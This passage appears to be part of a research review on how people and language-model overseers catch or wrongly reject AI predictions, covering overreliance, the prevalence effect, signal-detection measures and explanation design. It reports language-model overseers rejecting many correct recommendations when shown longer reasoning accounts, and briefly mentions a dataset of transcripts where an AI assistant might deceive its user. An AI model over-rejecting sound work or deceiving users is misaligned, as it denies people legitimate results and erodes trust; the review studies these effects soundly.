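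*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared decisions about tutoring that tutors and online participants made with and without an AI's suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion gave wrong answers more often than people who saw none. When the AI's label was the only help, tutors were wrong on 66 percent of these questions and online participants on about 76 percent. The tutors may have been better at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions, or they may have known more of the answers.

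In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct kind of help, showing people the two most likely answers according to GPT-5-mini, a language model, each with a short explanation. The questions came from a set of 1,886 that included science problems, long stories and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They tested this help only on questions where the model had low confidence, since human judgement should be most valuable there. Forty-six people answered with the suggestions, and the unaided answers came from a pool of 420 people. The main results cover 122 questions, with about three answers per question in each condition.

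| Share of people's answers that were right | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain in percentage points (95% interval) | 17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) | 5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The suggestions clearly helped when the model was right, but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overreliance. People adopted a suggestion 77 percent of the time when the model was right and still 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those who did not. Adopters could still be right presumably because one of the two suggestions was sometimes correct.

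These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that wrong suggestions draw people into error. On the questions the model got wrong, people without help were wrong four times in five, so the questions were hard for people too. The suggestions did not make people do worse on average. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain. It is about 12 points by a rough calculation from the published intervals, with a 95 percent interval from −2 to 26.

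Wrong suggestions may have done harm on some questions. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong and misled the majority, although most unaided people had been right. Some of these questions were tedious, such as those with deeply nested logical expressions, and Xu and colleagues think people used the suggestion as a shortcut. Each question had few answers, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. On 18 other questions, most people answered correctly despite two wrong suggestions.

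Showing people a model's answer lowers their sensitivity if it leads them to examine the case less. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave AI predictions too little weight. People can therefore undervalue an AI's answer and still let it replace some of their own checking.

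A displayed answer can also raise people's threshold for contradicting it, so that they examine the case as carefully as before but want stronger evidence before they disagree. Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment suggests indirectly that expertise may not prevent this shift. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold for reporting one.

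### Why people overlook rare things

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It matters in breast screening because, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have cancer.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a test of the effect in a practice of 14 radiologists. The researchers slipped extra cases into the normal workload, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The practice missed a larger share of cancers than six of its radiologists did in a laboratory test where cancers were common.

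When errors are rare, people expect to find none. This can raise their threshold, so that they need stronger evidence to report an error, and it can lower their sensitivity, because they may stop searching sooner.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined the effect by reanalysing experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into "blasts", which are cancerous, and non-blasts. In one experiment with 57 students, one group mainly sorted blocks of 80 pictures, of which 10 percent were blasts. The students knew this percentage and got no feedback after the practice rounds. On average, they missed 51.1 percent of the blasts.

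#### Why a majority vote made it worse

Organisations often collect several labels for each picture and take the majority, hoping that individual mistakes cancel out. Epping and colleagues simulated this by drawing seven students' answers for each picture. Voting reduced most kinds of error, but when blast prevalence was 10 percent, the majority missed more blasts than a single student.

The binomial formula shows why. Suppose each person recognises a blast with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of seven recognises it if four, five, six or seven people do, and adding the chances of these outcomes gives:

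P(majority recognises the blast) = 35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

Majority voting lowers accuracy when each person is right less than half the time. The students recognised 48.9 percent of blasts. With p = 0.489, the formula gives a recognition rate of 47.6 percent for the majority, which would therefore overlook 52.4 percent of blasts, compared with 51.1 percent for one person. Voting helps when people are right more than half the time. If each person recognised 70 percent of blasts, the majority would recognise 87 percent.

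Voting exaggerated the students' reluctance to report a blast. They were right about most non-blasts, so voting led to fewer false alarms but more overlooked blasts. In practice cells vary in difficulty, so voting improves accuracy on those that most people recognise and reduces it on those that most people overlook.

#### Balanced feedback and recalibration

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts appeared in 20 percent of the pictures that needed labels. A third of the pictures each user saw were test items with known answers, and users got feedback on these. Blasts made up 20 percent of the test items for some users and 50 percent for others. Within each group, some users answered yes or no and others gave a probability on a slider.

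When 20 percent of the feedback items were blasts, individuals overlooked about 35 to 40 percent of the blasts and raised a false alarm on about 10 to 15 percent of the non-blasts. With balanced feedback, they overlooked fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, as would happen if they had lowered their threshold for reporting a blast. The balanced test items also increased the overall share of blasts that users saw from 20 to 30 percent.

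The slider recorded doubts that are lost in a yes-or-no answer. When the researchers combined nine yes-or-no answers per picture under 20 percent feedback, the group missed 28 percent of blasts. Averaging nine probabilities instead made that share considerably smaller.

The researchers also corrected the probabilities with a formula that turns a stated probability p into an adjusted one, f:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

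The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. Raising β increases all the odds by the same factor, while α makes judgements more or less extreme. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1.1, the odds triple, and a judgement of 30 percent becomes 56 percent. The test items supply the true answers needed to find the best α and β.

Correcting each person's judgements separately raised the share of blasts that individuals overlooked under 20 percent feedback to about 60 percent, while false alarms fell to about 3 percent. The averages of nine corrected judgements were still too low. In one example, about three-quarters of the pictures with an average between 29 and 43 percent were blasts, but all of them were classified as non-blasts because the cut-off was 50 percent. A second correction, fitted to the averages, reduced overlooked blasts to about 9 percent and left false alarms at about 3 percent.

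The second correction did not involve looking at the cells again, so most of the blasts the group had missed must already have looked somewhat suspicious to its members. The group's threshold kept that suspicion from showing in its answers.

### Tests that vary an AI's error rate

The people in the blood-cell experiments labelled cells rather than auditing a model. A rare blast is like a rare model error, but an auditor also sees the model's answer, which is usually right. Seeing that answer might make errors easier or harder to catch.

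*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly. Participants had to say whether a picture contained a perfect T among L-like shapes. Simulated software drew a box around any T it supposedly found. Sometimes it boxed an L in a picture without a T, which participants could catch by looking inside the box. Other times it missed a T, and participants had to search the whole picture to find it.

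In the main test of error rates, 208 people used software that was right between 50 and 95 percent of the time. The table shows the share of errors they caught at three of the six accuracy levels.

| Software's accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a box around an L | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Found a T that the software overlooked | 66% | 67% | 52% |

People also rejected significantly fewer of the wrongly placed boxes when the software was 95 percent accurate than when it was 50 percent accurate. But each person saw only two such boxes at 95 percent and four at 90 percent, so the rejection rates at those levels are imprecise.

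The experiment also gives evidence that a displayed answer influences people. A separate group working without software found about 74 percent of the Ts. People with software found a smaller share of the Ts it missed, even though the researchers had recruited them from workers with a better record on the platform.

Three further experiments by Matzen and colleagues gave mixed results. In the first, people seemed to catch fewer errors as the software became more accurate, but the trend could have been due to chance. In the second, they rejected more wrongly placed boxes when the software was 90 percent accurate than when it was 80 percent accurate. In the third, they rejected fewer at 70 percent than at either higher level. The researchers had stopped requiring participants to have a good record, and many of these participants may have paid little attention at any error rate. In the second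 and third experiments, different groups rejected only 29 to 69 percent of the boxed Ls when the software was 70 percent accurate.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. Software recommended one, with 65 percent reliability for some people and 90 percent for others. Overall, reliability made no significant difference to how often people rejected wrong recommendations. However, people who saw a detailed breakdown of the software's calculations rejected 76 percent of wrong recommendations from the less reliable software and 65 percent from the more reliable software. Reliability made no clear difference among people who saw less detail, but the evidence that the effect of reliability depended on the level of detail was weak.

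People made correct decisions faster with the more reliable software, in about 14 seconds instead of 17. This may be because they checked it less, but the study did not record what they looked at.

Older research on automation is consistent with this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually.

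People probably miss AI errors more often when the errors are rare, but the direct evidence is much less consistent than the evidence from visual search. If the effect is real, experiments in which half the predictions are wrong will overstate how often people catch errors at work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives this warning about its own results, because its sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

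### Examples that make an error look reasonable

Showing someone why a model made a mistake can make the mistake seem less wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) tested this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A 6 with a small tail may look like a 0, and the training data may include similar 0s. Someone who sees those 0s beside the 6 can understand why the model chose "0".

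The 165 participants in the first experiment and 184 in the second rated how correct each of the model's labels was on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw the three training digits that best explained the label, and others saw three unrelated digits. The researchers also varied the share of wrong labels, from 3 to 60 percent in the first experiment and from 4 to 28 percent in the second.

| Average correctness rating of wrong labels | Unrelated digits | Explanatory examples |
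|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Second experiment | 1.24 | 1.40 |

In both experiments, the explanatory examples made wrong labels seem slightly more correct but had no measurable effect on ratings of correct labels. This suggests that the examples slightly lowered participants' sensitivity, their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. But correct labels already had average ratings of about 4.7, so their ratings had little room to rise. The same result could have occurred if participants had become more lenient toward all labels, meaning that their threshold for rejecting a label had risen.

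Seeing more errors also made people more lenient towards each one. In the first experiment, the average rating of wrong labels was 1.23 among people who saw 3 percent errors, 1.93 among those who saw 30 percent and 1.99 among those who saw 60 percent. In the second experiment, the rating rose less, by 0.31 points, between 4 and 20 percent errors. People's trust in the system nevertheless fell as errors became more common.

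This doesn't necessarily contradict the prevalence effect, in which people catch more errors when errors are common, because the tasks differ. Digits are easy to read, so there was little to overlook, and the ratings measured how people judged errors they could plainly see. The choice of digits may also explain part of the rise. At the lowest error rates, each person saw only one wrong label, and an unusually obvious mistake would have received a low rating whatever else they saw.

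Even the most lenient group rated wrong labels only about 2 out of 5 on average, and participants did not have to accept or reject the labels. The experiments show that examples and frequent errors can make people more lenient, but auditors would probably still have rejected most of these labels. Leniency would matter more in a task like identifying terns, where the auditor is less sure of the answer.

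### When accepting more errors is rational

Overlooking rare errors is arguably not a failure. When most predictions are right, an auditor should require strong evidence before rejecting one, as the formula for the best threshold implies.

An auditor with a d′ of 2 who counts both kinds of mistake equally should use a c of 0 if half the predictions are wrong. The auditor then rejects 84 percent of the wrong predictions and 16 percent of the correct ones. If 10 percent are wrong, the best c is 1.10, and the auditor rejects only 46 percent of the wrong predictions and 2 percent of the correct ones. This ideal auditor would miss 54 percent of the errors, slightly more than the 51.1 percent of blasts that the students overlooked at 10 percent prevalence. The students' miss rate therefore doesn't prove that they were biased.

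The correction for individuals in the field experiment made people overlook more blasts but probably reduced their total number of mistakes. If 20 percent of the pictures showed blasts, people would make about 17 mistakes per 100 pictures before the correction and 14 after it, based on the approximate rates. But fewer mistakes can still mean more harm if overlooking a cancerous cell is much worse than a false alarm. For the auditor with a d′ of 2, when 10 percent of predictions are wrong and a miss is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the best c falls to about −0.05, and the auditor would then catch 85 percent of the errors.

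Checking less can also be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of the time AI saves, weighs the time spent checking against the errors it prevents. Suppose each minute of checking finds half of the remaining errors, and another minute is worth spending only while the chance of a remaining error is above 1 percent. A worker who knows the model's error rate would then check as follows.

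| Model's error rate | Minutes of checking per output | Share of errors found | Errors left per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3 | 87.5% | 10 |
| 4% | 2 | 75% | 10 |
| 2% | 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 10 |

As the model improves, the worker saves time and finds a smaller share of its errors, but the number missed stays the same. *Counting the Bandages* shows that under other assumptions about how checking finds errors, this number can change as the model improves.

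A worker who overestimates the model's accuracy will check too little. In the experiment by Matzen and colleagues, some people used software that was right only half the time. Those who overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer on 67 percent of its errors, compared with 85 percent for those who estimated it correctly. Both groups did equally well when the software was right, so they differed in sensitivity and not just in threshold. Causation could run either way, since people who notice fewer errors will think the software is more accurate.

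A researcher can distinguish a rational threshold from inattention by comparing d′ at different error rates, since d′ should fall only if people look less carefully.

Another test is to give people a stronger incentive to avoid misses. Those who deliberately chose a high threshold should then lower it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the prevalence effect, so people have at least some control over it. The researcher still has to check d′, because people may also search for longer when they are rewarded.

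Planted errors that are obvious at a glance are especially informative, because anyone who looks at one has enough evidence to reject the prediction under any reasonable threshold. The boxed Ls were nearly this obvious. People who accepted them had probably not looked inside the box, and in the main experiment people accepted them more often when the software was rarely wrong.

Participants may still have had good reason not to look, since Matzen and colleagues paid them $2 each with no bonus for accuracy. An employer harmed by the errors would want more checking than participants paid this way have reason to do.

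## Why correct predictions are rejected

An auditor may reject a correct prediction because they can't tell it from a wrong one (low sensitivity, d′) or because they reject on too little evidence (a low rejection threshold, c). Raising the threshold fixes only the second problem. An auditor with low sensitivity who raises it will reject fewer correct predictions but also catch fewer errors.

The formula for d′ gives the false rejection rate, F, that an auditor must put up with to catch a share R of the errors:

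F = Φ(z(R) − d′)

Here Φ reverses z. It gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a point.

| d′ | F when catching 50% of errors | F when catching 80% | F when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 63% | 87% |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 74% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

The five-species volunteers in the tern experiment had a d′ of 0.82, so they would have had to reject about half of the correct labels to catch 80 percent of the wrong ones.

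A low threshold can cause many false rejections even when sensitivity is good. For the auditor with a d′ of 2 described earlier, the best c is 1.10 when 10 percent of predictions are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad. With c at 0, the auditor would catch 38 more errors per 1,000 predictions but wrongly reject 127 more correct ones.

### Instructions to be sceptical

The simplest way to make people reject more predictions is to tell them to be suspicious. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested this instruction on 131 people in four experiments. In two, people studied examples and then sorted unfamiliar geometric shapes into two types. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or AI-generated. The researchers ran each task once in a laboratory and once online.

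Everyone first sorted 216 images alone. In a later session they sorted 216 images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90 percent of the time for the first 72 images, then about 75, 60 and 45 percent in three blocks of 24, and about 90 percent again for the last 72. Overall, about 80 percent of the advice was correct.

The researchers told some participants that the AI was very good at the task, would make some errors and was worth using. They told others the same, but added that its errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition was useful for spotting the less obvious ones. They also advised this second group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

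The d′ in this study measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart, not how well they told right advice from wrong. Peters and Scharlau therefore measured how much each person's d′ changed between the first and second sessions. If someone relies on advice appropriately, their d′ should rise on images with correct advice and stay about the same on images with wrong advice.

They estimated these changes with a Bayesian model, which assumes each person's d′ and c come from a bell curve for that person's group and gives a range of plausible values for each. The model suits the design because people saw far less wrong advice than correct advice, so the estimates for wrong advice are less certain.

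| Average change in d′ with advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All images | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Images with correct advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Images with wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical group gained about 0.13 less from correct advice, and the 95 percent interval for this difference excludes zero. Wrong advice may have harmed them slightly less, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if the instruction made people slightly more likely to reject any advice.

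The evidence that the sceptical instruction did harm is weak, though. The overall gains of 0.89 and 0.85 have heavily overlapping intervals. The two groups followed the advice about equally often, and in the researchers' Bayesian comparison, the data on this were about 14 times more likely if the instruction made no difference than if it made one. One of the four experiments favoured the sceptical instruction. Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but the results better fit the description in their discussion, which is no change with a small tendency to worsen.

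The instruction's failure is unsurprising, because a general warning doesn't identify which predictions are wrong and so can't directly raise sensitivity. It could still lead people to examine each case more carefully, but there is no sign that it did here. The researchers gave the instruction only once, before the advice began. They cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced overreliance, and another from that year, by Metzger and colleagues, in which a disclaimer shown beforehand did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers.

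### Explanations that look wrong

A person may also reject a correct label because its explanation looks poor. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* tests two bird classifiers, CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr, that compare small patches of a new photograph with patches of training photographs. The explanation shows up to five training photographs of the predicted species, with boxes marking the five patches in each that best matched the new photograph.

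Those five patches may leave out a mark that identifies the species. Taesiri and colleagues present five cases in which CHM-Corr's label was correct but every volunteer who saw it rejected it. For a California Gull, the patches missed the tips of the wings, and the black tips of the legs were hidden in the photograph. For a Magnolia Warbler, the patches missed the stripes on the belly. A volunteer who knew to look for those marks would not have found them in the patches.

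In the other three cases, the researchers attribute the rejections to the photographs, in which they could see no distinctive features. Those false rejections look like a problem of sensitivity, since the volunteers would have had little evidence to judge by even with better-chosen boxes. The five cases are only illustrations. Two or three people judged each photograph, and the explanations for their answers are the researchers' own.

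A comparison within the study gives stronger evidence that the boxes themselves made people reject more predictions. Some volunteers saw the same kind of explanation with the boxes hidden. About 60 people used each version, and half of the labels were wrong. Some of the rates below, and all the values of d′ and c, are calculated from the published averages.

| Explanation | R | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
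| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 38.8% | 7.3% | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 53.5% | 14.0% | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 35.4% | 7.1% | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 50.3% | 15.1% | 1.04 | 0.51 |

With both classifiers, the boxes roughly doubled the false rejection rate and left d′ almost unchanged. The boxes did help people reject wrong labels, as Taesiri and colleagues conclude, but they seem to have made people readier to reject any label, much as the five-species photographs mostly did in the tern experiment. Accuracy rose by about four points because half the labels were wrong and the volunteers had been too reluctant to reject them.

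The researchers suggest that people lost confidence when a box highlighted background or some other uninformative patch. Such a box is a good reason to doubt how the classifier reached its answer, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. For example, the atheism message was labelled correctly even though its explanation highlighted "Posting". If the classifier often matches background patches when it is right, people who reject labels for that reason will reject many correct ones.

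The effect was much smaller for photographs of everyday objects, where the boxes raised the overall rejection rate by less than three percentage points. This is perhaps because people could recognise the object and needed the explanation less.

### Treating unconfirmed claims as wrong

An auditor may find no evidence that confirms or contradicts a prediction. Rejecting every such prediction would be a mistake unless correct predictions nearly always come with confirming evidence.

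Suppose 10 percent of predictions are wrong, and the file contains no confirming evidence for 70 percent of the wrong predictions and 40 percent of the correct ones. If an auditor rejected every unconfirmed prediction, about 84 percent of the rejected predictions would be correct.

*Beyond Accuracy*, the source of the two hypotheses about long records described earlier, found this kind of mistake among language models that audit another model's work. The researchers built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In each task, a user asks for a restaurant that meets several criteria, such as a low price, good food and good service, and an assistant recommends one that either meets them all or violates exactly one. The overseer sees the options and some review excerpts, and must accept or reject the recommendation.

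The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the account of how the assistant had reached its choice. Overseers saw no account, a four-step summary, a longer account in which the assistant checked each criterion in turn, or that longer account with a claim that the assistant had re-examined one criterion. In half of the trials, each review also had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five models judged every version three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgements.

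The table averages the five models for reviews without labels.

| Account shown to the overseer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | −1.12 |
| Check of every criterion | 100% | 60% | −1.59 |
| The same with a re-examination | 100% | 60% | −1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every error whichever account they saw. Across labelled and unlabelled reviews, each step up in detail multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44 on average (95 percent interval 1.28 to 1.63). At that rate, an overseer that rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations would reject about 48 percent with one more step of detail. Most of the increase came between the summary and the check of every criterion, and the final step brought no further increase.

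The published estimates of d′ stay between 2.25 and 2.68, so the change looks like a lower threshold for rejecting predictions. But these estimates are rough, because when an overseer catches every error, d′ depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. The rates themselves clearly show that the longer accounts led overseers to reject many more correct predictions but helped them catch almost no additional errors.

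The effect also varied widely between models. Without labels on the reviews, the false rejection rate of Qwen3-Next rose from 58 percent with no account to 96 percent with the longest one. For two other models with downloadable weights, MiniMax-M2.5 and Gemma 3, the rate rose by about 20 percentage points. The increases for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were smaller and not statistically significant.

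#### Evidence without a label

The researchers used two language models to sort the stated reasons for all 934 false rejections, and two people checked a sample. When the reviews had no labels, the stated reason for about 60 percent of the false rejections was that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. For instance, an overseer can't use a complaint about an $80 meal without knowing whether it concerns the recommended restaurant.

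Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this reason and reduced false rejections from 592 to 342, or from about 52 to 30 percent of the correct recommendations. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer cited a real but mistaken objection. In the other half, it rejected the restaurant because one of the criteria wasn't confirmed by any review.

When labels were added, some overseers seem to have kept the same verdict and given a new reason for it. Rejections that cited unidentifiable reviews fell by about 355, but the total fell by only 250, and rejections that cited a lack of confirmation rose from about 60 to about 170. The 60 percent figure therefore overstates how many false rejections the missing labels caused. It is a share of the reasons models stated, which may not be what produced their decisions.

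Even with labels, the three more suspicious models rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew longer, possibly because a longer account contains more claims, and an overseer that tries to confirm each one has more chances to fail. In this study, an unconfirmed claim was no reason to reject a recommendation, because every wrong recommendation came with a review that contradicted it. That information was not available to the overseers, so some of their caution was understandable.

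Qwen3-Next's reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so nobody could have used these scores to find the false rejections.

All the overseers in this experiment were language models, and nobody has tested whether the findings transfer to people. A person might skim a long account instead of checking every claim, which could make them more willing to accept the recommendation.

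### Accusatory verdicts

The content of a prediction can also affect how readily people reject it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a fictitious lie detector. Each of the 373 participants read ten short statements, about half of them lies, about events such as car accidents and operations, and saw the detector's verdict on each. The detector was right 89 percent of the time for some participants and 54 percent for others.

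The detector's verdicts ran from −50 (confident that the statement was a lie) to +50 (confident that it was true). Participants answered on the same scale, so the study measured how far their answers were from the verdict, not whether they accepted or rejected it. When the detector judged a statement to be a lie, people's answers were on average 19.4 points closer to "truthful" than the verdict. When it judged a statement to be true, their answers were 5.3 points closer to "lie". People's answers were further from lie verdicts when the detector was more confident.

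Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident accusations. But the same pattern would appear if people ignored the detector. Someone who gives every statement a mildly trusting +10 would differ by 15 points from a hesitant accusation at −5, 55 from a confident one at −45, and 35 from an equally confident verdict of truth at +45. The experiment had no group without a detector, so it can't show how much of the distance comes from rejecting accusations and how much from people's habit of giving moderate, trusting ratings.

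Participants paid some attention to the verdicts, since those with the better detector did much better. Loconte and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5. People with the better detector reached 0.76, while the detector alone reached 0.90. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, those figures correspond to a d′, another measure of the ability to tell truth from lies, of about 1.0 for the people and 1.8 for the detector.

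This drop in AUC is the study's best evidence that people rejected correct verdicts for poor reasons. A general reluctance to accuse would shift every rating toward "truthful" by a similar amount, so the order of the ratings would stay the same and the AUC would not change. The AUC fell because people's own impressions led them to rate some lies as more truthful than some true statements. The 54 percent detector had an AUC of only 0.54, so overriding it could not lower the AUC much. People reached 0.57 with it, which is not clearly different.

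People who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies deviated more from its predictions, with a correlation of 0.34. Laypeople generally do no better than chance at this task, so most of them were probably wrong to think so. The researchers suggest that people may also have been reluctant to call someone a liar because of the social consequences. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and it had no real consequences for the participants or the people whose statements they judged.

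Being able to choose whether to see a verdict may also affect whether people accept it. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 study by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who asked for a lie detector's verdict followed its accusations more often than people who had no choice about seeing it.

### Confidence in one's own wrong answer

People who have already reached their own answer may reject the model's because it differs, which is a mistake whenever the model is right. These mistakes add up quickly when the model is more accurate than the person. People could avoid many of them if they knew their own accuracy, but they are often confident when they are wrong.

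Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, studied people with a background in law and administration. Participants decided whether a statement agreed with a confidentiality contract, contradicted it or concerned something the contract did not mention. They had up to seven minutes per statement, and after a delay they could choose to see a language model's answer and its confidence. Five versions of the task, with about 35 to 40 participants each, added features such as feedback and explanations.

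In every version, people with access to the model scored 10 to 19 points lower than the model alone on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. In the simplest version, people's answers differed from the model's in 24 percent of the cases the model got right.

Despite these false rejections, they missed most of the model's errors. When the model was wrong, they found the right answer only 28 percent of the time. When both were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer as the model, so they rejected at most about 43 percent of its errors. These rates put their d′ between roughly 0.1 and 0.5. At that sensitivity, raising their threshold for rejecting an output would have prevented many false rejections, but it could not have made them good at finding errors.

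The time limit was part of the problem. In a small trial without the model, four of five people judged a statement about a long contract correctly. The researchers set the limit because they expected people with enough time to benefit little from the model.

Some apparent rejections also came from people who had not looked at the model's prediction and so could not have judged it. In the three versions for which the researchers report this figure, including the simplest, people looked at the model's answer in fewer than four of six cases on average. They may have felt no need to look, since participants rated themselves moderately to highly confident even when they were wrong, and they seldom answered "I don't know".

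Feedback after each decision raised people's accuracy from 77 to 84 percent on cases the model got right, and also improved it on cases the model got wrong. With versions that added explanations to the feedback, accuracy reached 86 and 87 percent on cases the model got right, but was only about 15 percent on cases it got wrong.

#### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

Experts working in their own field made far fewer of these mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams, who played 24 games with a choice of 16 AI systems. For one type of question, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points. The study recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

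The human players' first answer was right 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 81.7 percent for the final answer. Picking the better AI answer on every question would have reached 77.6 percent. By the researchers' count, teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. These rates are shares of different sets of cases, so the first mistake was not necessarily more than twice as common as the second.

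The low rates partly reflect how often the players had no answer or were unsure of it. In those cases, about half of the total, they adopted an AI answer 96 percent of the time. They rejected correct help mainly when they already had an answer, especially when one of the AI teammates agreed with it. When the players were wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time.

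Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it could also be a reasonable policy that failed in those cases. A team that sees two answers against one has some reason to stay with the two, and the 64.5 percent figure includes only cases where the two were wrong. Showing a bias would also require knowing how often the players were right to keep an answer that one AI teammate shared. The players would still be overconfident if they treated that agreement as independent confirmation.

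The confidence scores did little to settle such disagreements. When teams chose an answer because of its score, they were right 52 percent of the time. The 16 systems came from different builders, so a score of 90 percent from one did not mean the same as 90 percent from another. Explanations that cited particular clues in the question were more useful. Players who saw these explanations abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often. This comparison is observational, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

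Teams could also reject an AI's answers before seeing them. In another part of the game, an AI teammate could answer on the team's behalf, and the players could mute it for the rest of the game, which blocked its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but the ninth, a strong team, muted too aggressively and lost correct answers it could have used. The researchers estimate that 73 percent of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment and 18 percent came earlier. The early decisions missed that moment by more, almost ten questions on average in a twenty-question game.

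### When frequent rejection is worth its cost

Many false rejections can be a reasonable price for catching errors. Suppose some change to the task raises R by ΔR and F by ΔF. With an error base rate of e, the change is worthwhile if:

cost of a miss / cost of a false rejection > ((1 − e) × ΔF) / (e × ΔR)

With CHM-Corr, the boxes on the bird photographs raised R, the share of wrong labels people rejected, by 14.7 percentage points and F, the share of correct labels they rejected, by 6.7. Half the labels in the experiment were wrong, so the boxes were worth having even if both mistakes were equally bad. On the full set of test photographs, the classifier mislabels only about 17 percent. For every 1,000 of those labels, people using the boxes would catch about 25 more errors but reject about 56 more correct labels. The boxes would then be worth having only if missing an error were at least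 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a correct label. It could be that much worse in a survey of a rare species, but probably not in a holiday photo album.

The longer accounts in *Beyond Accuracy* are much harder to justify. The paper calculates that when half the recommendations are wrong, showing a check of every criterion is worthwhile only if missing an error is about 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation. If one in ten were wrong, the ratio would be about 135. The true ratios could be very different, because both figures depend on the 1.4 percent of errors that overseers missed without an account, which is about four judgements out of 285.

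When a detector judges whether someone is lying, the harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting its verdict depends on what the verdict is. Accepting a wrong accusation harms an innocent person, while rejecting a correct one lets a liar go. If the first is three times as bad as the second, the rule from the discussion of confidence scores is to accept an accusation only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be correct. For a verdict of truthfulness the harms are reversed, so the auditor should accept it if it is at least 25 percent likely to be correct. The auditor can therefore be right to reject an accusation and accept a verdict of truthfulness from the same detector at the same level of confidence.

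That reasoning does not justify routinely rejecting the 89 percent detector's accusations. If its accusations are right 89 percent of the time, an auditor with no other evidence should reject them only if a false accusation is more than about eight times as bad as an undetected lie. A court might well consider a false accusation that much worse, but an insurer deciding which claims to recheck probably would not, because rechecking does little harm to an honest customer.

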